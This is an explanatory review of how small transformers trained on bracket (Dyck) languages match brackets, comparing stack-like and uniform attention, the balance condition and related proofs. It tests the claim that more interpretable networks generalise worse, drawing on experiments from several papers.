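# Whether more interpretable small transformers generalise worse than opaque ones

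## Bracket languages, small transformers and the claim to be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers inspect the numbers inside the network and try to describe, in terms a person can follow, the procedure those numbers carry out. Some of the field's most tightly controlled experiments train small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) only on strings of brackets. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), for example, studied two-layer networks with roughly 15,000 to 138,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. With networks this small and a task this simple, researchers can measure both how easily a person can read a network and how well it handles strings unlike those in its training data.

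The question is whether more readable networks generalise worse. They might, because a readable network is usually a restricted one, and the restriction may rule out whatever an unrestricted network uses to handle unfamiliar strings. But classical learning theory associates simplicity with good generalisation, and *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) discusses a conjecture that makes this link explicit for transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The conjecture is that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones.

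### Brackets, depth and the stack

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings over a given set of bracket types. The string [()] belongs to it but ([)] does not, because pairs may not cross. With a single bracket type, counting is enough to check a string. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, states that no prefix may contain more closing brackets than opening ones and that the totals must be equal. With several types, counting is not enough, because ([)] meets both conditions but is incorrectly nested.

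A stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only, is enough to check that brackets match. Going from left to right, one puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, and at each closing bracket one removes the top item and checks that the types agree. After the first three symbols of `([{}])`, the stack holds `(`, `[` and `{`, with `{` on top. The `}` then removes the `{`, the `]` removes the `[`, and the `)` leaves the stack empty. The number of items on the stack, called the depth, equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets so far, and here it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Depth alone does not determine which closing bracket may come next, because that depends on the type of the top item.

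Dyck-(k, m) is the language with k bracket types and a nesting depth of at most m. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, which studies recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads one symbol at a time. They limited the depth because people rarely embed clauses more than three deep. The limit also means that a machine with finitely many states can process the language, though the number of states can be very large. In Dyck-(20, 10), which several of the later experiments use, a full stack of open brackets can take 20¹⁰ forms, about ten trillion. Hewitt and colleagues point out that for large k and m a training sample contains only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so a network that succeeds cannot have memorised them one by one.

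Bracket languages are a useful test case partly because they are less artificial than they look. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that any context-free language (the class that formalises recursive nesting) can be obtained from a Dyck language by two simple operations. A bracket and its partner can also stand hundreds of positions apart, so the task demands memory over distance. Most usefully, the experimenter knows a correct algorithm and can compute the true depth and the true top of the stack at every position, then compare any proposed account of the network with them, which nobody can do for English. However, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that success on brackets depends on retrieving one earlier symbol, and that such a task may favour concentrated, easily readable attention more than tasks that combine several pieces of information would.

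### What a transformer does with a bracket string

A transformer replaces each symbol, or token, with a list of learned numbers called its embedding, and combines this with information about the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and in the usual design each part adds its output to the vector it received.

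Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, the network computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three learned matrices. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₛ exp(qᵢ · kₛ)

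output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

Both sums run over the positions up to and including i. The output is a weighted average of values, and the table of weights is the attention pattern that researchers plot and inspect.

Suppose the network has processed ([{} and must predict the next token. The most recent unmatched opening bracket is the [ in position 2. Under stack-like attention, nearly all the weight at position 4 falls on position 2, so the weighted average of the value vectors almost equals that bracket's value vector. Under uniform attention, each of the four positions gets a weight of one quarter. The same attention formula can produce both patterns, and transformers can solve the bracket task with either in the second layer.

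The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix, which lets it convert an average into something closer to a decision. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the vector to a standard length. Two vectors that pointed in the same direction are then identical, even if their lengths differed, and this matters a good deal for what an attention pattern can reveal.

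The network is trained to predict the next token. Given a prefix, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the matrices to raise the probability of the token that followed. Training does not supply the depth or the stack. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that at most one closing bracket is legal at any position. After `([{}`, for example, the next token can be `]` or, if the depth limit allows, any opening bracket.

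### Strings unlike the training data

Generalisation tests for bracket networks rely on a string's structure, which is its sequence of openings and closings without the bracket types. The structure of ([{}]) is open, open, open, close, close, close. If a training set contains this string and others with at most eight brackets and a depth of at most 3, one example string can illustrate each of the usual tests.

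| Test | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | {[()]} | The bracket types only |
| Unseen structure | ([]{}) | The pattern of openings and closings, absent from the training set |
| Greater length | ([]{})[()] | Ten brackets, where training stopped at eight |
| Greater depth | ([{()}]) | Four brackets open at once, where training stopped at three |

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built the unseen-structure test by sampling 200,000 training strings from Dyck-(20, 10) and testing only on strings whose structure matched none of them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) recreated that split and added a depth test with strings from Dyck-(20, 20). To test generalisation to longer strings, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) trained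 on strings of up to 700 tokens and tested on strings of 700 to 1,400 tokens in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*.

Unless it is very short, a fresh string from the training distribution will almost always have a structure that was not seen in training, because the number of possible structures grows so quickly with length. Three pairs of brackets can form 5 structures, ten pairs 16,796, and twenty pairs more than six billion, before the depth limit removes some. Friedman and colleagues report in their appendix that the longest string in their seen-structure set has length 30, and that results on fresh strings from the training distribution are nearly identical to those on long strings with unseen structures. They treat the seen-structure set as the in-distribution test and the unseen-structure set as the departure from it, but the seen-structure set is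 the less typical of the training distribution, and a drop in accuracy between the two may be partly due to length. Tests on deeper or longer strings than the training distribution could produce are less ambiguous.

Sharma and colleagues' results on "out-of-distribution" lengths and depths call for similar caution. The training set in their length split has 759 strings of at most 64 tokens, but the network was trained on 10,000 strings of up to 512 tokens. The split appears to divide the data for their probes, which are simple models fitted to the network's internal activations to predict depth or distance. It therefore tests how well the probes generalise to other strings, rather than the network.

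Results also differ between tests. The networks of Friedman and colleagues were nearly perfect on unseen structures but reached about 75% on greater depth. Yao and colleagues found that networks with the two standard kinds of position encoding failed on strings longer than any in training, while networks that represented position as a single, steadily increasing number stayed near-perfect. Learned encodings failed because training had never adjusted the numbers for positions beyond 700. Unless readable and unreadable networks use the same position encoding, researchers comparing them could wrongly blame readability for failures that the encoding caused.

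### Why only distant closing brackets count

Much of a random bracket string is unpredictable, because wherever another opening bracket is legal, it may be any of the k types. Sharma and colleagues report that next-token accuracy rises from 25% to 77% towards the end of a string, even though their base networks correctly predict between 98.2% and 100% of distant closing brackets.

If the next token is a closing bracket, the top of the stack determines its type, so a prediction of that type can be scored as right or wrong. Many of these predictions are too easy. In {}, for example, a network could get the closing bracket right by copying the type of the previous token, without keeping track of anything. Murty and colleagues therefore score only closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening brackets, and Friedman and colleagues do the same. Hewitt and colleagues instead compute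 accuracy separately for each distance and average over the distances, so that the many short pairs don't outweigh the few long ones.

The ten-position score measures only memory for bracket type over a distance, which is narrower than the word "accuracy" suggests. Murty and colleagues rank the correct closing bracket only against the other closing brackets, so chance is 5% for twenty types. A network at depth 10 could give most of its probability to an illegal eleventh opening bracket without lowering its score. Remembering the bracket type is the hard part of the task, but a network can do it without having learnt the whole language.

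### Five meanings of "interpretable"

The oldest meaning of "interpretable" in this literature is stack-like attention. Yao and colleagues cite a 2020 observation by Ebrahimi and colleagues that the second layer of a two-layer network trained on brackets often places virtually all its attention weight on the opening bracket at the top of the stack. Anyone who knows the stack algorithm can recognise it in a plot of these weights.

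Other researchers leave the network unchanged and interpret a simplified proxy, a copy with some internal representation replaced by a simpler one. Friedman and colleagues made such copies by keeping only the few directions in which queries and keys vary most, or by replacing each query and key with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres. They also tried giving all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This approach depends on faithfulness, which is how closely the copy's behaviour matches the original's.

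Researchers can also build readability in before training starts. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) presents a method for training transformers that convert deterministically into discrete, human-readable programs. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) summarises one of the method's constraints, that each variable gets its own part of the network's vectors so that a person can see what each component reads and writes. Weight-sparse transformers are a looser version of this approach. Training forces most of their weights to zero, in the hope that the remaining connections will be few enough to trace.

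Finally, a network may count as interpretable because researchers can extract a program from it after ordinary training. Huang and colleagues translate the network into an enormous RASP-like program, then remove or simplify the parts that make little difference to the output. They call the result faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the network's prediction at every position that counted in training.

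A network can be interpretable in one of these senses but not in another. Few attention patterns are easier to describe than uniform attention, but a reader can't see a stack in it. Likewise, "opaque" always means opaque to some method of reading the network. For instance, the extraction method of Huang and colleagues replaces layer normalisation with a fixed linear operation. If that replacement changes a network's behaviour, the extraction may fail, though another method might still be able to read the network.

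### Three comparisons

The claim is that among networks of the same size, trained on the same strings and equally accurate on them, those that can be interpreted with a given method do worse on a given test of generalisation than those that cannot. People often confuse this comparison between trained networks with two others, one between a network and a simplified copy of itself, and one between a network trained under a readability constraint and an unconstrained network of the same size.

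Even among trained networks, the answer depends on what "interpretable" means. Murty and colleagues measured two internal properties of networks of different sizes on two English sentence tasks. The shallowest networks had the sparsest attention, which could reasonably be called the most readable, but they never generalised to new sentence structures. The networks that generalised best were those whose computation a tree-shaped procedure could approximate most closely, which is also a kind of readability. The same set of networks can therefore support the claim under one meaning and contradict it under another, and this also applies to networks trained on bracket strings.

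Comparing a network with a simplified copy of itself tests the method used to read the network. Friedman and colleagues found that copies fitted to training data generalised worse than the originals, whereas the copy with all-or-nothing attention did slightly better at greater depth. Neither result compares one trained network with another. Suppose network A answers 95% of deep closing brackets correctly and its copy 70%, while network B answers 80% correctly and its copy 79%. B is more readable, because its copy is close to faithful, but it generalises worse. If A instead scored 80% and its copy 55%, while B scored 95% and its copy 94%, the gaps between original and copy would be the same, but the more readable network would generalise better. An experiment that reports only these gaps therefore cannot show whether more readable networks generalise worse.

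A constraint imposed during training affects which solutions training can find as well as the form of the finished network. *Learning Transformer Programs* reports that its networks can struggle to learn on longer inputs, and that for many tasks the training procedure fails to find a perfect program that can be written by hand in the required form. In those cases the search method is the problem, since a readable solution exists. Difficulty in learning from long inputs also differs from poor length generalisation, which concerns inputs longer than any in training. These failures are a drawback for anyone who wants to train such networks, but they are not evidence that ordinary networks that happen to be readable generalise worse.

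The inference also fails in the other direction. Even if the more readable networks from ordinary training generalised better, forcing a network to be readable need not help it generalise, because both properties might stem from a lucky starting point or a suitable number of layers. Wen and colleagues faced this problem with a property of attention that they call balance, which requires that a matched pair of brackets leave later predictions unchanged. Networks with more balanced attention tended to generalise better, but to find out whether balance itself helped, they had to train further networks with a penalty for imbalance.

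## Two ways a two-layer transformer can match brackets

To predict a closing bracket, a network has to recover the type of the bracket at the top of the stack. Yao and colleagues proved that two layers are enough by constructing the weights by hand, with stack-like attention in the second layer. Wen and colleagues later proved that uniform attention also works. Both constructions first compute the depth at every position in much the same way, but they differ in how the second layer uses depth to find the bracket type.

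### Computing depth from an average

The first layer of Yao and colleagues' network uses uniform attention. Each opening bracket has the value +1 and each closing bracket the value −1, so the values up to position i add up to the depth dᵢ. Attention averages these values, so the output is dᵢ/i. In the prefix `([]{`, the depths are 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the averages are 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/2. The average is a poor substitute for the depth because positions 1 and 2 have the same average despite their different depths, and the two positions at depth 2 have averages of 1 and 1/2.

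Layer normalisation removes the division by i. The feed-forward part first combines dᵢ/i with 1/i, which an extra attention head or the position encoding can supply, to form the pair

(dᵢ/i, (m + 2 − dᵢ)/i)

where m is the depth limit. Both entries have the same divisor, so i affects the length of the pair but not its direction. Rescaling the pair to a standard length gives

(sin θ, cos θ), where tan θ = dᵢ/(m + 2 − dᵢ)

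and this depends on the depth alone. With a depth limit of 3, the pair is (1, 1.5) at position 2 and (0.5, 0.75) at position 4, and both become (0.55, 0.83). Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, but the network carries the negatives of both numbers alongside them, so the mean is already zero.

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that soft-attention networks cannot predict unbounded Dyck languages perfectly if a small change in their input can only cause a proportionately small change in their output. Yao and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, because dividing by a number as small as 1/n magnifies differences about n times.

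### Attending to the top of the stack

Once the network has computed the current depth, d, it can locate the top of the stack, which is the most recent opening bracket that raised the depth to d. That bracket must still be unmatched. If a later bracket had closed it, the depth would have fallen to d − 1, and only a more recent opening bracket could have raised it to d again.

Yao and colleagues turn this into an attention score from position i to position j:

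score(i, j) = 20m² (cᵢ · cⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

Here c is the normalised pair that represents depth, n is the maximum length, and oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The dot product is largest when the two depths agree, the 2oⱼ term favours opening brackets, and the j/n term breaks ties in favour of the later position.

In `([]{`, with a depth limit of 3, the scores from position 4 to the four brackets are about 171.5, 182, 169.5 and 182 before the position term j/n is added. `[` and `{` tie because both raised the depth to 2. The position term breaks the tie in favour of `{`, which is correct because `]` has already closed `[`. If `}` comes next, the depth drops to 1 and `(` in position 1 has the highest score.

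Yao and colleagues' second layer gives all its weight to the highest score, even though the tie-break can be as small as 2/n. An ordinary softmax can imitate this only if the network multiplies the scores by a large factor that grows with n. If all the weight goes to the highest score, the attention part outputs a copy of the vector at the top of the stack. The MLP then only has to convert the bracket type into the matching closing bracket and allow opening brackets if the depth is below m.

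Each vector needs entries in proportion to log k, whatever the depth limit m, whereas a recurrent network needs memory proportional to m log k. But the entries need about log n bits of precision, because otherwise different positions would share the same code. Yao and colleagues believe the construction explains the stack-like attention that Ebrahimi and colleagues observed in trained networks. It would also explain why the pattern becomes less regular in deeper strings, since the map from depth to direction is hard to learn and to extend.

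### Adding and cancelling under uniform attention

Uniform attention cannot pick out a position, so the network has to recover the top of the stack from a sum over the whole prefix. Wen and colleagues make this possible in their proof by giving each combination of bracket type and depth its own direction in the network's vector space. An opening bracket adds the direction for its type and depth, and its matching closing bracket subtracts it. The closing bracket's type and depth determine that direction, because its depth is always one less than its partner's.

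For `([]{`, the calculation runs as follows, with square₂ standing for the direction that belongs to a square bracket at depth 2.

| Token | Depth after it | Contribution | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | + round₁ | round₁ |
| `[` | 2 | + square₂ | round₁ + square₂ |
| `]` | 1 | − square₂ | round₁ |
| `{` | 2 | + curly₂ | round₁ + curly₂ |

The matched pair no longer appears, and the remaining terms give the stack, with a round bracket at depth 1 and a curly bracket at depth 2. The deepest remaining bracket determines the type of the next closing bracket, which here is `}`.

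In this example the last token is the top of the stack, so the network could have taken the answer directly from that token, as Wen and colleagues' MLP does after every opening bracket. The sum is essential after a closing bracket. If the next token is `}`, it subtracts curly₂ and leaves round₁. The vector for `}` gives the current depth, 1, but no information about the `(`. The MLP finds the bracket type left at that depth and predicts `)`.

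Attention again produces an average instead of the sum. The construction puts a starting token with a value of zero in front of the string, so after `([]{` five positions share the weight and the output is 0.2 round₁ + 0.2 curly₂. In `([][][][]{`, which has the same stack, eleven positions share it and both coefficients fall to 0.09. Layer normalisation rescales both outputs to 0.71 round₁ + 0.71 curly₂, so the MLP receives the same input from attention in both cases. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, but this has no effect because Wen and colleagues choose directions whose entries add up to zero.

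After rescaling, each of d open brackets has a coefficient of 1/√d. At depth 10 that is 0.32, still well above zero. Without a depth limit, the coefficients could become arbitrarily small, so a fixed MLP could no longer distinguish them from zero.

The first layer can use uniform attention too. It computes the depth as Yao and colleagues' first layer does, but compares it with the contribution of the starting token, which is always 1 before averaging. Averaging scales both equally, so their ratio is still the depth. Without a starting token, a network with uniform attention would give the same output for a prefix and for the same prefix written twice. For example, it could not distinguish `(` from `((`, even though a depth limit of 2 allows another opening bracket only after the first.

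### The balance condition

Uniform attention is only one of many patterns under which matched pairs can cancel. To describe them all, Wen and colleagues assume what they call a minimal first layer, one whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. Write e(x) for the first-layer vector of bracket x, and W_K and W_Q for the second layer's key and query matrices. The balance condition is that

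(e(o) − e(c))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(q) − e(q′)) = 0

for every opening bracket o with its matching closing bracket c, and for any two closing brackets q and q′ that leave at least one bracket open.

The gap between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same from every such closing bracket. Suppose the opening bracket always scores 2 higher. Softmax then gives it e² (about 7.4) times the weight of its partner. If the partner's value vector is 7.4 times as long and points the opposite way, the two cancel. But if the gap were 2 from one position and 0 from another, no fixed pair of value vectors could cancel in both cases. Uniform attention meets the condition because every gap is zero.

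Wen and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers two-layer networks with a minimal first layer. If such a network reaches the lowest possible loss on bracket strings of every length, it must satisfy the balance condition, provided that the value vector of every bracket remains non-zero after layer normalisation subtracts the mean. Conversely, if the first-layer vectors are linearly independent in the way the theorem specifies, a network with balanced attention can reach the lowest loss. The proof relies on choosing the value matrix and the MLP to suit the attention, so balanced attention alone does not guarantee the lowest loss.

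The proof makes several idealised assumptions. It uses squared error as the loss, whereas language models normally minimise cross-entropy. Because some tokens have a true probability of zero, a network could reach the lowest cross-entropy only with infinite weights. The MLP in the second half of the proof has six layers instead of the usual two. The first four identify the last token, its depth and the bracket type at the top of the stack, and the other two convert these into probabilities. Wen and colleagues think this construction could probably be improved.

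The theorem also requires layer normalisation without a safeguard that real networks usually include. In Wen and colleagues' notation, layer normalisation divides a vector by its length or by a constant, whichever is larger, and the theorem sets the constant to zero. If the constant were positive, the average vector would become shorter than the constant after enough matched pairs. The rescaling would then stop compensating for string length, and the signal from the open brackets would shrink as the string grew.

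The minimal first layer is the assumption that matters most for comparing the two constructions. Wen and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues' first layer as an example, but only the part that calculates depth is minimal. The full network also passes each token's position to the second layer, which needs it to break ties. Without positions, the two opening brackets in `[][` would have identical vectors and receive identical weights, so attention could not pick out the later one. A minimal first layer therefore rules out strictly stack-like attention on such strings.

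Wen and colleagues reply that relaxing the assumption can only add solutions. This is a good defence of the claim that uniform attention works, but it does not show that networks that use position must be balanced. Yao and colleagues' network does not satisfy the balance condition. With a depth limit of 3, and ignoring the small position term, a `[` at depth 2 gets an attention score about 8.5 lower than its partner's when the closing bracket attending to them is at depth 1, but about 12.5 higher when that closing bracket is at depth 2. The network still predicts correctly because it gives neither bracket in the pair any weight.

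### Inserting a matched pair again and again

The proof that balance is necessary uses an idea from the pumping lemma, a standard result about repeating part of a string in a regular language. It starts with a prefix that ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open, and inserts the same matched pair β times at a point where it is legal. The correct prediction does not change, because the top of the stack stays the same.

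Let v be the sum of the weighted value vectors from the original prefix, and let s be what one inserted pair contributes. After layer normalisation, the attention output is

(v + βs)/‖v + βs‖

If s is zero, β has no effect. Otherwise, βs dominates as β grows, and the expression approaches s/‖s‖, which no longer contains v, the only term that held the type of the open bracket.

Suppose v is (1, 0, 0) when the open bracket is round and (0, 1, 0) when it is curly, and each inserted pair leaves a small remainder of (0, 0, 0.1). After ten insertions, the normalised outputs are (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0, 0.71, 0.71), which are easy to separate. After a thousand, they are about (0.01, 0, 1) and (0, 0.01, 1). The MLP is a continuous function with fixed weights, so its predictions for the two strings must converge, even though the correct next bracket is `)` for one and `}` for the other. A network that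 is correct at every length therefore cannot leave any remainder.

### Unlimited length and approximate balance

A two-layer transformer with uniform attention, a starting token and no position encoding can generate Dyck strings of any length. This is Corollary 1 of Wen and colleagues' paper, and it follows from the sufficiency half of the theorem. The only order information the transformer uses is that each position attends to itself and earlier positions.

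The network handles strings of any length, but only up to a fixed depth, because it has a separate direction for each bracket type at each depth and none for deeper brackets. The upper bound on its width also grows with k²m², which is 40,000 for Dyck-(20, 10). Yao and colleagues' two-layer network also has a fixed depth limit. They describe an extension without one, but it requires n as an extra input, and the dot products for different depths may then differ from 1 by as little as about 1/(10n²). They doubt that training would produce it. The two-layer constructions therefore show that perfect generalisation to longer strings and unseen structures is possible, but they provide less evidence about generalisation to greater depth.

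No training run reaches the lowest loss exactly, so Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version, Theorem 2. For strings of length N, the remainder that a matched pair leaves behind can be at most C/N times the size of the signal from a short prefix of open brackets. C depends on the loss, the depth limit and how sharply the MLP can respond to a change in its input. Doubling the length therefore halves the largest remainder allowed, as one would expect if remainders add up.

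The loss has to be extremely small for this to apply. If the probability of an opening bracket is q, it must be below

(q(1 − q)/k²)ᴺ ε

for a small ε. With two bracket types, q = 0.5 and N = 40, the factor in front of ε is less than 10⁻⁴⁸. The proof needs accurate predictions on two particular strings, and because any one long string is so improbable, a network could get both wrong with almost no effect on its average loss. Theorem 2 is therefore a mathematical reason to expect approximate balance, but it guarantees nothing about networks with realistic losses. It also runs in one direction only, since a nearly balanced network may still predict badly.

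### Reading the whole network instead of the attention pattern

Wen and colleagues count only stack-like attention patterns as interpretable. Uniform attention fails that standard completely, because its plot is the same for every string of a given length. In slides for the paper, they remark that balanced does not mean interpretable.

However, the network as a whole has a simple description that anyone can carry out on paper. For each bracket type and depth, it keeps a tally of openings minus closings, and the type whose tally is 1 at the current depth is the top of the stack. In Yao and colleagues' network, attention selects a position and the MLP translates the contents of that position. With uniform attention, the MLP makes the selection instead, after attention has added everything up, so an attention plot does not show it.

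The proof of Theorem 1 supports a more general version of this reading. In any network that meets the theorem's assumptions and predicts perfectly, matched pairs cancel before layer normalisation. After a closing bracket that leaves others open, the attention output therefore depends only on the starting token, the unmatched brackets and the bracket just closed. The output is still a weighted sum over the stack, even if the attention plot looks almost random. Although the theorem implies that attention weights are an unreliable guide, a researcher can check a trained network for this cancellation by inserting a matched pair and measuring how much the attention output changes.

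*The Transformer Cookbook* gives a two-layer network that checks whether a string with a single bracket type is correctly nested. The first layer uses uniform attention to compute the running balance of openings and closings, and flags any position where closings outnumber openings. The second layer averages the flags. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) verifies that a string is correctly nested exactly when the final balance and accumulated error are both zero. This network needs no layer normalisation, because zero divided by any length is still zero.

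A trained uniform-attention network may still be hard to read. The tally describes hand-made weights with one direction for each type and depth, and there is no reason to expect training to arrange them so neatly. The MLP that performs the selection may also be much harder to inspect than an attention plot. But difficulty in reading the MLP does not show that the network lacks an intelligible algorithm. Wen and colleagues criticise "myopic" methods, which examine one component at a time, and they accept that researchers may still work out the circuit of a particular network.

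### Stack-like attention without a position encoding

Corollary 1 might seem to give uniform attention an advantage on long strings. Yao and colleagues' position term is j/n, where n is a maximum length chosen in advance. If strings were much longer than n, the term would eventually outweigh the preference for opening brackets, and attention would go to the wrong token.

This limit is specific to the construction. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, proved that three layers can generate Dyck languages of unlimited depth without a position encoding. Their first layer derives a substitute for position from the starting token and the rule that positions cannot attend to later ones. The second layer counts depth, and the third uses both results to find which type of closing bracket is legal next, much as Yao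 and colleagues' second layer does.

| Final attention layer | Layers | Width grows with | Position encoding | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like, with j/n | 2 | log k | Yes | Limited |
| Uniform | 2 | k²m² at most | No | Limited |
| Stack-like, position computed internally | 3 | log k | No | Unlimited |

Hayakawa and Sato assume numbers of infinite precision and acknowledge that some steps involve large values that real hardware may be unable to represent. They also place layer normalisation inside the feed-forward part, which is unusual, and do not know whether their proofs depend on it.

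They trained networks on strings with eight bracket types and up to 700 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 840. Averaged over five runs, networks with a position encoding were more accurate at the training lengths but much less accurate beyond them, while networks without one lost only a little accuracy. The experiment compared position encodings, not attention patterns, so it is no evidence for either way of matching brackets. The proof does show that stack-like attention can, in principle, generalise as far as uniform attention and to greater depth, so the mathematics does not force a trade-off between a readable attention pattern and generalisation.

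### How errors grow with length

The constructions generalise perfectly because their weights are exact. With inexact weights, small errors accumulate as strings get longer, whichever pattern the network uses.

If the top of the stack scores 10 higher than every other position in a stack-like network, softmax gives it about 22,000 times the weight of any other position. It then receives 97% of the total weight in a string of 700 tokens, but only about half in a string of 22,000. The pumping argument therefore applies to stack-like attention as well, unless the gap in scores grows with length or the other positions' contributions cancel. Huang and colleagues likewise mention that unbalanced attention may eventually hurt accuracy on unboundedly long inputs.

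Uniform attention has no large score gap to suppress old brackets, so it relies on the contributions of matched brackets cancelling out. If each matched pair leaves a remainder 1% as long as an open bracket's contribution, a hundred identical pairs leave a remainder as long as the full contribution. A stack-like network with the 10-point gap would shrink the same remainders by a factor of 22,000, but real networks may have much smaller gaps or much better cancellation. Which pattern works on longer inputs depends on the weights learned in training.

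## Attention patterns and accuracy in trained networks

Hand-built weights show that a two-layer transformer can match brackets with either stack-like or uniform attention. They do not show which pattern training produces, or whether networks that learn a readable pattern do better or worse on unfamiliar strings.

### A starting symbol and a stack-like pattern

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads, which run separate attention calculations in parallel. The training strings had 2 to 50 tokens and the test strings 76 to 126. At every position, the network had to predict all the brackets that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. Only one of the network's two versions received an extra starting symbol before each string.

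| Bracket types | Test length | Correct with starting symbol | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76–100 | 93% | 15% |
| 2 | 102–126 | 59% | Under 1% |
| 4 | 76–100 | 94% | 43% |
| 4 | 102–126 | 72% | 9% |

Scoring whole strings makes the gap look larger than it is for single predictions. If errors were independent, a model would need 99.9% accuracy per position to get 93% of strings of about 88 tokens right, and about 97.8% to get 15% right. Still, the version without the symbol made many times more errors.

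Ebrahimi and colleagues also scored readability by comparing the second layer's attention with a real stack. They called the attention compatible on a string if at least one of the four heads gave its highest weight to the most recent unmatched opening bracket at every closing bracket that left others open. The version with the starting symbol was compatible on all strings of the lengths used in training and on most longer ones. With two bracket types, the version without it was almost never compatible, even on strings of 40 to 50 tokens, where its predictions were close to perfect.

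The two networks were the same size, were trained on the same strings and were about equally accurate on them. The readable one generalised far better, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. However, the networks also differed in the starting symbol, which could have helped regardless of readability. The symbol gives the network something to attend to when the stack is empty and a fixed reference for measuring depth. It may therefore have produced both the stack-like pattern and the better generalisation, without one causing the other. Ebrahimi and colleagues also report only one accuracy per version and language, with no spread over random starting weights.

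A second piece of reported evidence is a correlation of about 0.9 or more between compatibility and accuracy in the networks with the starting symbol. But this correlation was measured across string lengths from 50 to 100, and both quantities fall as strings get longer. They would therefore correlate even if more readable networks were not more accurate.

### Forty networks and many patterns

Wen and colleagues found that training does not usually produce stack-like attention, so there are unreadable networks to compare with readable ones. They trained networks with two layers and one head on complete strings from Dyck-(2, 4) with fewer than 28 tokens, then tested them on predicting the last bracket of prefixes that ended in a closing bracket. Every network was at least 97% accurate in distribution, although the second-layer attention differed from one random start to the next. Networks whose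 attention the researchers had fixed to be uniform did just as well, with more than 99% accuracy.

Wen and colleagues measured how much two networks' attention patterns differed on the same string by summing the squared differences between their weights. They averaged this "attention variation" over networks from 40 random starts. On the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`, it was 2.20 for networks with a position encoding and 2.27 for networks without one, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. All stack-like patterns for a given string are nearly the same, so the variation among stack-like networks would have been close to zero.

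Variation close to the random baseline of 2.85 does not show that the trained patterns were almost random, because 2.85 is not the maximum. Random patterns spread their weight over many positions, so two of them differ only moderately. If two networks each put all their weight on a single position, but never the same one, they would differ by 2 at each position and by about 30 over the whole string. Among networks trained on incomplete strings without a position encoding, the variation reached 14.51, far above the random baseline, because some attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the first. Both patterns are easy to describe, so a reader might still be able to understand each network even when the variation between them is high.

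Low variation does not imply readability either. When Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer with a fixed code for each combination of bracket type and depth, the variation between networks fell to 0.24, but most of the attention patterns were still not stack-like across the fixed codes they tried.

The first layer is much easier to explain. Across eight combinations of language and network depth, Wen and colleagues found first-layer variation between 0.05 and 0.23, and second-layer variation between 5.1 and 9.3. In three-layer networks, they describe the first layer's attention as close to uniform. This would be expected if trained networks compute depth by averaging, as both hand-built networks do, and then differ in how they use it.

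### Balance and accuracy on longer strings

All these networks were accurate on in-distribution strings, so Wen and colleagues looked for a property that would separate networks that generalised well from those that generalised poorly. They found that the networks were much less accurate on prefixes of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length.

They tested balance, the requirement that matched pairs of brackets cancel. To measure how badly a network violates it, they divided the size of what one matched pair leaves behind in the attention output by the size of the signal from a short prefix of open brackets. They then averaged this ratio over bracket types and depths. Among networks with the fixed first layer, those with higher balance violation tended to be less accurate on long strings.

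This correlation could be a coincidence of training, so Wen and colleagues also tried to change the balance directly. During training, they gave the network a string such as `([]` on its own and again with up to four nested pairs in front of it, as in `[()]([]`. The added brackets are matched, so they should not affect the predictions for the rest of the string. The researchers added a "contrastive" penalty that grew with the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. Networks trained with the penalty had less balance violation and were more accurate on long strings.

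The results suggest that training a network to ignore matched pairs helps it with long strings, and that balanced attention is probably part of the reason. They do not prove that balanced attention causes better length generalisation, because the penalty acts on the network's outputs, and the network can reduce the difference in any way, including through the MLP. The penalty also exposes the network to strings up to eight tokens longer than those it would otherwise be trained on, which could explain some of the improvement, though eight tokens is a small step towards 400.

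In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report that the negative correlation between balance violation and accuracy disappeared when they trained on incomplete strings. The penalty still reduced the violation and improved accuracy considerably. Balance may therefore be worth encouraging even when measuring it would not identify the best network.

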